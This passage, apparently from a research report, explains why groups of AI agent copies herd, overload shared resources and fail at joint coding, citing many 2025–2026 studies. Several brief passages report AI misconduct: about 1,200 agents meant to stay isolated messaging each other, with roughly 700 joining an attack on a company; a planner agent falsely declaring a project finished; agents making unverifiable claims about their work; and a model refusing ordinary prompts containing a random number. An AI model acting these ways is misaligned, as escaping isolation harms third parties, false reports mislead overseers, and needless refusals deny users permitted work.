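Computing services have the same problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to finish within four rounds. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. A server that received more requests than it could handle accepted some at random and rejected the rest.

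In the control without an outage, servers A and B could complete six jobs and two jobs per round, respectively, so together they could have finished all 16 jobs in two rounds. The agents, copies of GPT-6 Luna, could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. The same sequence occurred in all 12 groups. All 16 agents first chose A, which completed six jobs. The ten rejected agents then switched to B, which had been idle but could complete only two. The remaining eight switched back to A, leaving two jobs for the fourth round. When the researchers hid the request counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the groups finished sooner.

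In the main experiment, server A was out of service for two rounds and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable, so agents had little reason to try it. In one test, none of 1,152 decisions by Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 sent a job to A. When the status report was a longer version that gave each server its own timestamp, adding a short description of how A might recover led 58 per cent of Luna agents and 99 per cent of Haiku agents to try it. With the compact version, hardly any agents tried A even after the description was added.

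To test whether agents could share the recovered server, separately from whether they could find it, the researchers set up a final round with nine jobs left. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. All nine agents saw a correct record that A had just completed a request. Sending seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every valid request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread its requests but sent 147 of 216 to the smaller server, B, and completed 4.88 jobs on average. If each agent had chosen at random, with a 0.74 probability of picking A, they would have completed 7.40 jobs on average.

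If eight agents choose A, the ninth has a six in nine chance of success there and would certainly succeed at B. But the nine agents had identical prompts, so reasoning that leads one of them to choose B can lead them all to choose it. Telling them that nine agents remained did not solve this problem. Haiku still always chose A. Luna spread out more with one version of the status report and less with the other.

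The success record still raised Sol's average from 2.12 completed jobs to 6.00, because without it most Sol agents had not tried A. It made little difference to Luna and Haiku in the same test, since about half of their agents were already choosing A.

### Different numbers for different agents

In the participation task described earlier, agents did better with private random numbers. Ezaki and colleagues also gave agents random numbers in the server task, but didn't tell them what the numbers were for. All nine agents in a group received the same number in one condition and different numbers in another. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

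| Model | No number | Same number for all nine agents | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Both conditions used the same prompts, grouped differently. Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to A when group members shared a number and 158 when their numbers differed, so its overall preference hardly changed. But in seven of the 24 groups with a shared number, most agents chose B and completed only two to four jobs. In a related test, Sol chose B only when its number was at least 0.7.

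Private numbers are therefore not a general solution. Haiku did not use them, Luna's small gain could have been due to chance, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained one.

An explicit rule worked for some models when it covered every agent. The researchers gave each agent a random number between 0 and 1 and told those with numbers below 0.22 to choose B. When the rule also told everyone else to choose A, Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and averaged 7.46 jobs. When it let the others choose, Haiku still averaged 7.33, but Luna's average fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of the agents left free to choose also chose B.

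Herding matters most when capacity or time is short. With nine jobs and one round left, A can complete only six, and ignoring B leaves two places unused. With two rounds left, A can complete up to twelve jobs, so all nine finish even if no copy uses B. If only six jobs remain, one round at A is enough. Haiku and Luna lost no work in tests of the last two cases.

### How software describes the situation

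An agent depends on software to describe its surroundings, and the format of that description can affect a whole group. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 simulated agents on a circle. At each step, an agent read where the others were relative to itself and chose to move forward, stay or move back. The agents had no goal and no instruction to join the others.

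One format summarised the agents' positions on a circle in six numbers, and another, a histogram, listed the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle. GPT-5.4 mini agents gathered in one place in all 12 runs with the summary and in none with a histogram. When each move was large, Claude agents gathered in every run with a histogram and in none with the summary. The agents synchronised without trying to, like the routers that Floyd and Jacobson studied, but whether they did so depended on the format and the model.

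In that comparison, the summary left out some details that the histogram contained, so the format and the information changed together. In a separate test on individual answers, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini the same six numbers as ordinary text and as a table, and in some cases its choices changed. They have not tested whether a change in format alone would make a group gather or scatter. If it did, the effect would be easy to overlook, because a programmer tidying up a status report would not normally expect to affect how copies coordinate.

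### Does diversity help?

Copies may crowd together because they are alike, but *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) argues that using different models can make overloading more frequent. In the experiment, seven agents shared a resource that had room for between one and six of them at once. When it had room for fewer than four, diverse agents that learned from experience overloaded it more often than the simplest population of identical agents. When it had room for four or more, these diverse agents did best, and with room for five or more they almost never overloaded it.

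The models were versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT with at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Johnson chose them to represent small devices without a reliable internet connection. Each model predicted how many agents would try to use the resource next. Other software converted that prediction into the probability that the agent would try to use it, and gave each agent a disposition somewhere between always following its prediction and always opposing it.

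The identical agents that did best under scarcity chose at random and were not language models. Johnson calculated what would happen if each agent tried to use the resource with a probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. He also calculated the result for identical models that learn, and these did worst of all because learning could lead all seven to act together. Among agents that learned, diversity therefore reduced overload under scarcity.

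The range of dispositions may explain much of the remaining overload. Johnson spaced them evenly, so for every agent that tended to follow its prediction, another tended to oppose it. If their models make the same prediction, these tendencies cancel out and about half the agents try to use the resource, whatever its capacity. Three or four attempts overload a resource with one place but not one with five. This matches Johnson's finding that diversity starts to help when capacity reaches about half the number of agents. The match is only approximate because the dispositions changed as the agents learned.

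If seven agents shared a resource with room for one, and each tried to use it with a probability of one in seven, they would overload it about 26 per cent of the time. Johnson's most elaborate agents, which could also form groups, overloaded it 91.5 per cent of the time. He suggests that a city with seven electric cars and two chargers should give the cars identical cheap software. This is good advice if the software makes each car try to charge with a probability of two in seven. If it always makes the same choice for every car, all seven could go to the chargers at once.

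*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) examined how model capability affects overload when four agents share a resource that only two can use at a time. Larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had flipped a coin to decide whether to use the resource, they would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent of rounds on average.

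This is weak evidence that capability itself caused harm. Mori and Johnson caution that the runs with large and small models may also have differed in the personalities assigned to agents and in how the software added randomness. Personality had a large effect in another of their tests, which used only large models and had three agents share a resource that only one could use. Cautious agents overloaded it in 25 per cent of rounds and optimistic agents in 89 per cent. The two-road results do not settle the question either, since reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini but froze Luna.

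The two lines of research conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the two-road game, extra travel time comes from drivers favouring one road too strongly on average and from day-to-day swings in their choices. Diversity can reduce herding and swings, but it does not guarantee the right average. A mixture of followers and avoiders sends about half the drivers to each road, as the two-road game requires. In Johnson's game, the same mixture leads far too many agents to try when only one in seven can succeed. Gemini's agents had a similar problem with the servers. They spread out, but too many chose the smaller server, so they completed less work than models whose agents all chose the larger one.

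Weighted coins can make the agents' choices independent and give the right average, but whoever sets the odds has to know the capacity and the number of agents. It is unclear whether a mixture of current models would also do better than copies of one model. Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups of models on the two roads, and they name this as a next step.

### Watching and talking to each other

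Most of these agents knew little about one another, but letting them observe more does not necessarily help. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested ten copies of a small Qwen model in six games, including a version of El Farol, and varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see. In games where the agents gained from agreeing or from learning about a discovery, seeing more either helped or made no clear difference.

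In the El Farol game, the group's total score was 192 when agents saw none of the others' individual choices and 125 when they saw all of them. Both scores were far below the roughly 821 that a group would have earned under the game's scoring rules by sending six agents to the bar every time. A group that never went would have scored about 128. The prompt told agents that going was usually the better choice, which may have encouraged crowding. This was the only congestion game in the study.

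Copies can take on different roles by talking to each other. Takata and colleagues let 20 copies of GPT-4o move around a simulated bar, talk to others nearby and keep their own memories. In ten runs, the number inside settled slightly above the 60 per cent limit. The copies started without memories but came to act differently from one another, and in one run a copy repeatedly left the crowded bar and said it was making room. The copies had no assigned task, so the runs show what they tended to do, not how well they could share the bar if they tried.

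These games are far simpler than most work that organisations would give to copies. They involve two or three options, brief prompts and usually no way to agree on a plan. In the two-road and server experiments, each decision came from a fresh call to the model, so it could not build on its earlier reasoning. Each agent also tried to shorten its own trip or complete its own jobs, and copies with a common goal might behave differently. The exact figures are also uncertain. When Luna was not given the success record, the share of its requests that went to server A ranged from 27 to 52 per cent across separate tests with the same prompt.

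Ezaki and colleagues suggest having one coordinating AI assign the work. It would see all the waiting jobs and subtract each assignment from the available capacity before making the next. They have not tested this, and they propose comparing it with an ordinary scheduling program, which might work just as well.

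## How well do groups of AI agents work together on real tasks?

Groups of AI agents do best when a job splits into parts that each agent can finish and check alone. When the parts depend on one another, a group often does worse than a single agent and usually costs more. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where automatic tests can check whether the combined result works. Unlike players in the congestion games, agents on a software project can often see some of each other's work, and an operator can give them separate tasks.

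### Sixteen agents and a compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Carlini described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler from scratch. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini put no agent in charge and gave the agents no way to send messages. Each worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent added a file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git made the second choose another. Agents often changed the same code, but they could usually merge the changes themselves.

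This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents started compiling the core of the Linux operating system, which is one large job. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini found that having 16 agents no longer helped.

He solved the problem by changing the test so that GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compiled only the rest. If the result failed, the fault was somewhere in the files the new compiler had compiled, and an agent could narrow it down by giving some of them back to GCC. The random selection gave the identical agents different bugs in different files, which split one job into many. Some pairs of files worked individually but failed together, and finding those took a further search.

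After two weeks and just under $20,000, the 16 agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler. It could build Linux for three families of processor and passed 99 per cent of most test suites. It still relied on GCC for one start-up step on one of those families, and the code it generated was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. The compiler expert Chris Lattner, in a review quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, compared the result to "a competent textbook implementation". Carlini reports no run with a single Opus 4.6 agent, so it is hard to say how much the other 15 added.

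### Hundreds of agents and a web browser

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, also began with agents of equal status. In January 2026, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reported that the agents recorded their work in one shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it. Others failed while holding it, or changed the file without locking it first. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases* puts the figure at one to three.

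This can happen if each agent needs the lock for a third of the time it spends on a task. Three agents can then keep the lock in use constantly, and adding 17 more only makes the queue longer.

The team then replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control, which checks for conflicts only when an agent saves a change. The agents spent less time waiting, but they still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for the whole project.

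Cursor therefore separated planning from programming. In the final design, a main planner divides the project and can hand parts of it to other planners. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, without contacting other workers, and reports back to the planner that assigned the task. In an earlier version, one agent handled planning, supervising, reviewing and merging. It sometimes stopped for no clear reason or reported that the project was finished when it wasn't.

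Some attempts at quality control slowed the system. Cursor added an agent to check and merge everyone's work, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so the team removed it and the workers resolved conflicts themselves. Requiring every change to be free of errors also failed, because one typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin's team decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and suggested a separate clean-up before release.

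With this design, the system made about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak. In about a week, the agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. These counts measure activity more than quality, and Lin describes the browser as research that Cursor never meant for outside use. The agents also overloaded a machine's disk when hundreds of them compiled the same large program on it. A later run with the program split into smaller parts was several times faster.

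Large numbers of agents have also cooperated without anyone organising them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined an attack on another company. These figures show how many agents took part, but not how much more they achieved than a smaller group would have.

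### One agent or several?

Field reports rarely compare groups of agents with a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), using six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave single agents and groups the same total computing budget, so each agent in a group had a smaller budget than an agent working alone.

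The benefit of using a group depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a single agent averaged 35 per cent, while a group with a coordinating agent averaged 63 per cent. In the group, one agent could study a company's official filings while others examined news and operations. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, the single agent averaged 57 per cent and the coordinated group only 28 per cent. In one example, a lone agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A group assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent had necessary work.

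Across all the tasks and types of group, the average change in performance from using a group instead of a single agent was close to zero. Extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could succeed about 45 per cent of the time. That threshold is rough, because Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in results that were not used to fit it.

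*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two agents can make compatible changes to the same program. Its 652 tasks are built from 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature, working on its own copy of the code, but the two could message each other. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features.

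In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. If each agent added a feature that had to work, and features succeeded independently, the extra features alone would lower success to about 57 per cent with three agents and 47 per cent with four. The actual results were well below that, which suggests that larger groups also had more trouble fitting their work together.

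Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, ran a similar test with newer models. In some tasks, two agents had to agree on how their parts would connect. The parts would not fit together if, for example, one agent wrote a function that returns a list and the other wrote code that expects a dictionary. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both sets of instructions solved 86 per cent of these tasks, while two agents unaware of each other solved 57 per cent.

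In the harder tasks, both agents had to change the same code, and their changes conflicted unless someone designed a combined solution. The single agent solved 62 per cent of these tasks and the pair solved 16 per cent. Telling each agent about the other made no significant difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Agents that took turns on the same code solved around half the tasks, but the last of 100 agents would have to wait for the other 99.

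Mediratta and colleagues deliberately chose harder tasks in which correct solutions to the two halves would fail if simply merged, so these scores don't show how often agents' work conflicts in everyday programming. Two agents that know nothing of each other should do badly on such tasks. The small gain from letting agents exchange messages is more informative, because they then had a chance to avoid the conflict.

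### Newer models and longer projects

Several programming products now let a main agent decide whether to start subagents, helpers that each take part of the job. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran three such products on 354 tasks, with subagents switched on and off. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on two of their five benchmarks. Tasks in one benchmark involve fixing a single problem in an existing program, while tasks in the other involve making a long series of connected changes.

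| Model | Single repair, alone | Single repair, subagents allowed | Long project, alone | Long project, subagents allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71 | 71 | 21 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83 | 59 | 7 | 21 |
| Kimi K3 | 77 | 59 | 25 | 25 |

Subagents did relatively better on the long projects, but the sample included only 28 of these, of which Opus 5 solved six with subagents allowed and two without. Allowing subagents multiplied the text that the models processed by between 1.4 and 3.3. It also raised average running time in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. When both methods solved the same task, the run with subagents allowed finished first in only 28 per cent of cases.

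In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) found a small benefit from subagents with still newer models. Agents had to build whole programs without seeing the tests used to grade them. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by about one to five percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better.

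The gain from using multiple agents was larger on hard tasks, but much of it did not require cooperation. In one task, agents had to recreate a database tool and could run the original for comparison. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped when its program passed 47 per cent of the tests, while a run with subagents reached 77 per cent. The single agent reached 75 per cent when given one extra sentence of instruction, to examine the original thoroughly before starting. The later GPT-6.1 Sol checked more of its own work and reached 88 per cent alone, and subagents added only two points.

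Subagents may still help on very long jobs. Lyu and colleagues let agents work on three hard tasks for up to 20 hours of agent time. The groups eventually overtook single agents at equal cost, except when the groups' code broke. A long-running agent tended to keep making small changes to the same code, whereas each subagent started with an empty conversation. Regularly restarting a single agent gave it some of the same advantage. The groups also split their code into more files, which seemed to help when a single agent had put nearly everything into one.

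### Communication, planning and sameness

Using different models would not prevent most of the failures in these studies. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand. They attributed 42 per cent to agents that knew about their partner's work but carried on as if it did not exist, 32 per cent to broken or unverifiable promises, and 26 per cent to poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. In one run, an agent said it had added a check at certain lines, but the merged program did not contain it. Its partner could not verify the claim because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the program.

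Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly raise their success rate. Merge conflicts occurred in 29 per cent of runs that began with a plan and 52 per cent of the rest. But two agents could agree on who would edit each line and still choose incompatible values for the same setting. Mediratta and colleagues likewise found that agents usually discussed the right subjects but then read messages too late or failed to follow the agreed design.

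Weak planning caused other failures. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 had 40 minutes to rebuild a tool for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent divided 22 commands among 20 subagents. It assumed they had two hours and waited for all of them to finish, but only two reported back before the deadline. The main agent never tested or completed the combined program, which passed 92 of 440 tests. More communication between the subagents would not have corrected the main agent's mistake about the time limit.

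Li and colleagues found 804 coordination problems in 1,062 runs. In 19 per cent of the problems, the main agent used up its budget by starting too many subagents, and in 16 per cent subagents stopped too early. Incomplete instructions and missing agreements about how parts should connect made up less than 4 per cent. Simultaneous changes to shared files accounted for 26 per cent, including cases in which one agent overwrote another's finished work. Different models could overwrite each other's files in the same way, so this is mainly a problem of access to shared data.

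Preventing simultaneous work can be more effective against such collisions than warning about it. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes scripted tests in which *n* agents rewrite one file at the same time. Even with a warning system, the tests produced *n* − 1 conflicts, because each warning came after the edit. A planner that scheduled the edits eliminated the conflicts with up to 32 agents. The agents still have to take turns on the file, so the group can be faster than one agent only if they also have other work to do.

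Sameness is a more likely cause when agents independently choose the same task. Carlini's agents usually took the "next most obvious" problem, and copies may agree on which problem that is. A shared list of claimed tasks can prevent much of this duplication. Sarkar (2026) reports in *Before the Pull Request* that his own coordination software cut the share of work that repeated a teammate's task from 78 per cent to zero and more than tripled useful output. The Linux bug is a less certain example of sameness because it blocked the whole job, so sixteen different models might have hit it too.

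The closest comparison of like and unlike agents is inconclusive. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines pairs of code changes that AI agents had proposed at the same time. When merged, 20 per cent of pairs from the same kind of agent conflicted, against 42 per cent of pairs from different kinds. The pairs came from different projects, however, which may explain some of the gap. In 60 projects with both kinds of pair, the rates were 28 and 43 per cent, a difference that could have arisen by chance. The test also counted only conflicts in the text of the code, so it would miss changes that merge cleanly but then fail to work together.

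## Would foresight let intelligent copies avoid collective failure?

Foresight should let intelligent copies avoid many of the failures that bring down ordinary fleets, but in experiments so far, copies that think about one another have also failed in new ways. The case for optimism has four premises:

1. Engineers understand these failures and have remedies for them, such as jitter and retry budgets.
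2. Copies can agree on rules before they start work.
3. Each copy has a good model of the others, because they run the same model as it does.
4. Copies that share an aim have no motive to break the rules.

If the 1,200 supermarket tills were intelligent, they could arrange in advance to act at different moments, using only a list of tills and a simple rule. The case for foresight is weaker when copies meet a situation that their rules don't cover, or when the danger lies in a detail that nobody has examined.

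### Shared aims without a shared convention

Copies that share an aim have no motive to defect, but they still have to work out what to do. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on nine small games in which all players receive the same reward. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

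The light works perfectly if both players give "on" the same meaning, cat or dog, but they have had no chance to agree on one. If Bob reads the light as Alice intended with probability *p*, signalling earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) points on average. Removing the wall earns 5 for certain, so signalling is better only if *p* is above 75 per cent.

Pairs of different models mostly chose to signal and scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning was inherently better, then chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention.

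Gemini coordinated with itself because it always used the same convention. But models coordinated worse when told that their partner was an identical instance. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75 per cent of trials. Once told this, it did so in about 5 per cent, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. A light that is always on gives Bob no information, so his guess is worth nothing on average. Hayler and colleagues conclude that the models behaved as though they had a consistent idea of the natural convention, when they had none.

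More capable models were not reliably better at this. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe strategy that several much larger models missed, but they also used it less after learning that their partner was a copy. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

### Rules agreed in advance

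Hayler and colleagues gave both players a general rule to avoid any signal or division of roles that would work equally well in reverse. Players then consistently removed the wall, and the rule reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

However, the rule made players too cautious in games where they could have established a convention as they played, and they kept choosing the safe option. An automated search found a shorter rule, which is to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It worked better than the first for Grok 4.1 Fast, but the researchers say neither rule suits every problem.

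A company that starts its own copies can also assign their tasks beforehand. Agreement in advance is therefore the most secure of the four premises, provided that someone anticipates the situation. However, a mistake in a shared rule affects every copy that follows it.

### What a copy learns by predicting a copy

Knowing how another agent thinks is usually an advantage, but it doesn't help identical agents act differently, as the two robots at the charging bays showed. If each avoids the option it expects the other to take, both move to the same alternative.

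If no option stands out, a copy can only guess. It is as unsure of the other copy's choice as it is of its own, because the other's choice comes from a separate random draw that the first copy can't see.

A forecast that everyone shares can also make itself false, as in the El Farol bar problem. Suppose many drivers expect a share *x* of traffic to use the first of two identical roads, and each takes the road they expect to be emptier. If *x* is above 50 per cent, everyone takes the second road and the true share is zero. If *x* is below 50 per cent, everyone takes the first and the true share is 100 per cent. Only a forecast of exactly 50 per cent can come true, but it gives no driver a reason to prefer either road. To split evenly, the drivers still need some way to choose differently, such as coin flips, names or different habits. This may be why extra reasoning was unreliable in the two-road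 experiment, where it eased the jams for one model and left another stuck.

### Reading the scene instead of the other agent

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared methods that predict other agents with their method of the same name, which doesn't. Each agent first works out from the shared situation whether the work is already divided. It then decides whether each target requires the agents to meet, split up or take turns. Finally, it derives a division of labour for the whole team and takes the part that goes with its own label. For example, the agent labelled Leader might take the first target on the list and the one labelled Follower the second.

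The experiments tested this on three benchmarks without letting the agents communicate. In DivvyBench, which was built for these experiments, two agents have ten steps to take eight targets. Some targets count only if a single agent selects them, and others only if both agents select them in the same step. In GovSim, five agents harvest for up to 12 rounds from a pool that regrows but collapses if it falls below five units. In Overcooked, two agents prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. All the agents in the main tests were copies of one Qwen model.

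The table leaves out two of the six methods that the researchers used for comparison. The DivvyBench columns give the percentage of episodes completed.

| Method | Targets to divide | Targets to take together | Both kinds | GovSim: share of rounds survived | Overcooked: output relative to ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct: take the most useful action | 41 | 97 | 57 | 27% | 1.00 |
| Hayler and colleagues' first rule | 57 | 67 | 36 | 59% | 1.16 |
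| Classic theory of mind: predict the others, then respond | 73 | 87 | 54 | 32% | 1.41 |
| HypMinds: test hypotheses about the others | 66 | 62 | 47 | 47% | 1.49 |
| Theory of Scene | 99 | 100 | 99 | 85% | 1.67 |

In the classic method, agents predicted their partner's target correctly more than 90 per cent of the time when they had to meet, which they could do without the predictions. When they had to split up, they predicted correctly only about 30 per cent of the time, and seeing the partner's earlier choices did not improve this.

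In GovSim, each agent is rewarded for its own harvest, so an agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to take its share first. When all five act on this forecast, they empty the pool and make the forecast come true. A copy could instead ask what would happen if all five took as much as it did. Theory of Scene agents did something close to this, dividing the sustainable harvest by the number of agents. Because the GovSim agents had separate rewards, their collapses aren't evidence against the premise about shared aims.

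Both the labels and the reasoning method were necessary. With randomness switched off and no labels, agents using Theory of Scene completed only 0.7 per cent of the episodes in which they had to divide the targets. Calling the agents A0 and A1 raised the completion rate to 92.7 per cent, and calling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100 per cent. Agents with these labels but not the method completed none of the episodes.

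Randomness is a weaker substitute. If two agents choose among eight targets with the same probabilities, they pick the same target at least one time in eight, whatever those probabilities are. To finish in the minimum four steps, they must pick different targets every time, with eight, six, four and then two left. The chance of that is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27 per cent.

These results are better evidence for rules agreed in advance than for unaided foresight. Yuan and colleagues told the agents which kinds of target to look for, and DivvyBench consists of two of those kinds, so near-perfect scores there are not surprising. The lead was smaller in Overcooked. Yuan and colleagues also tested only open models with 9 to 35 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find a suitable division without being shown the method.

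Still, a lack of information was only part of the problem with prediction. The researchers gave the classic method the same questions about roles and targets that Theory of Scene uses. Its success rate rose from 73 to 89 per cent when the agents had to divide the targets among themselves, but fell from 87 to 69 per cent when they had to take targets together. The agents still acted on their predictions of each other, and those predictions did not always match.

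### Agents that noticed they were oscillating

Recognising a collective failure isn't always enough to end it. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten agents played a guessing game. Each agent chose a number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. Agents saw their own past guesses and whether the total had been too high or too low, but not the others' guesses or the group's size.

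If all ten agents guess 12, the total is 120, and if they all guess 13, it is 130. They can reach a target of 127 only if their guesses differ, for example if seven guess 13 and three guess 12. If they all follow the same search method, their total keeps jumping from one side of the target to the other.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first gave only the game's instructions. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, occupation and personality. The third added advice to think about what the others might guess and complement them. Personas gave the agents stable differences in behaviour, and the advice increased those differences. With the advice, the agents' guesses also became more informative about the group's next error, which Riedl interprets as better alignment on the shared goal. But the success rate did not differ significantly between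 prompts.

He then ran about 100 groups per prompt with each of four other models. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Model | Instructions only | With personas | With personas and advice about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

All four models were more successful when the agents had personas, but three of them were less successful when the agents were advised to think about others. The smaller differences could be chance. It didn't seem to matter which personas the agents had, so the benefit may have come simply from making the copies different.

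Qwen3 agents often wrote in their reasoning that the group was oscillating. They were right, but many kept reconsidering their guess without settling on one. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". An agent could see that someone had to change course but had no way to know who. Some agents made the problem manageable by assuming, falsely, that the others would stay constant. Riedl reduced the looping by adding one line to the prompt that told agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once.

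Every agent in these experiments had instructions to search by halving the range, which made the copies more likely to move together. All five models are also old. A newer model might do better, especially if it could choose its own strategy, but it would still have to decide which copies should go up and which should go down.

### Known dangers and states never visited

The remaining premise, that engineers understand these failures, is true of the general kinds. A copy that reviews a design can recognise unlimited retries, or 1,200 timers set to the same second, because the danger is visible before anything goes wrong. Latent defects, such as Amazon's, are harder to foresee because they do no harm until rare conditions occur together.

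Suppose a harmful order of events occurs once in ten million updates. A test of one million updates has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, but a fleet that makes ten million updates a day will encounter it about once a day. A large fleet can therefore reach states in a day that its designers never saw in testing.

Copies could narrow this gap by writing more tests and proofs than a human team has time for. Each method leaves something out:

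- **A simulation** can try thousands of combinations of load and settings, but it reproduces only the behaviour that its authors put into it.
- **A load test** runs the real software, including details that nobody thought to model. It covers only the sizes and conditions tested, and few companies can test a fleet twice as large as the one they own.
- **A formal proof** covers every order of events that its model allows, however rare, but nothing outside the model.

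It is much harder to prove how a language model agent will behave than how an ordinary program will, because the agent's next step can depend on any text it reads. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by proving properties of the software around the agents. For example, a queue that accepts only as much work as a server can finish in time protects the server from overload, whatever the copies send.

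### Simulating a fleet that includes the simulator

Copies could also try to foresee trouble by simulating one another, but the computation required grows quickly. If each of 1,000 copies simulates the next decision of the other 999, the fleet makes 999,000 simulated decisions for every 1,000 real ones. If each simulated copy also simulates all the others, every real copy must simulate about a million more decisions, and there is no natural point to stop. The situation may change while the simulations run. If the copies act on the result, the forecast also has to include their reaction to it.

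Yuan and colleagues saw part of this problem in GovSim with 100 agents. Agents using a method called HypMinds tried to predict 92 of the other 99 on average, and 48 per cent of their decisions were lost because the responses were too long or unreadable. Agents using another method, ProAgent, predicted six others and lost 7 per cent of their decisions. Predicting a total, such as the expected load on a server, takes much less computation, as does letting one copy plan for the rest.

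A good method can still fail if it has to be right every time. In longer games about a shared pasture, half of the Theory of Scene groups had exhausted the resource by round 12. They usually harvested a sustainable amount, but in a single round divided up the whole pool instead of the sustainable half. If the risk of this mistake was the same in every round, it was only about 6 per cent, but the pool could not recover once it happened.

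### The solar inverters that would have switched off together

In Germany, people foresaw a coordination failure among solar power systems and corrected it. Europe's electricity grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), and the frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. Solar panels feed the grid through devices called inverters. Until 2011, German rules required inverters on local networks to disconnect if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was harmless when there were few inverters, because losing a few small systems makes almost no difference to the grid.

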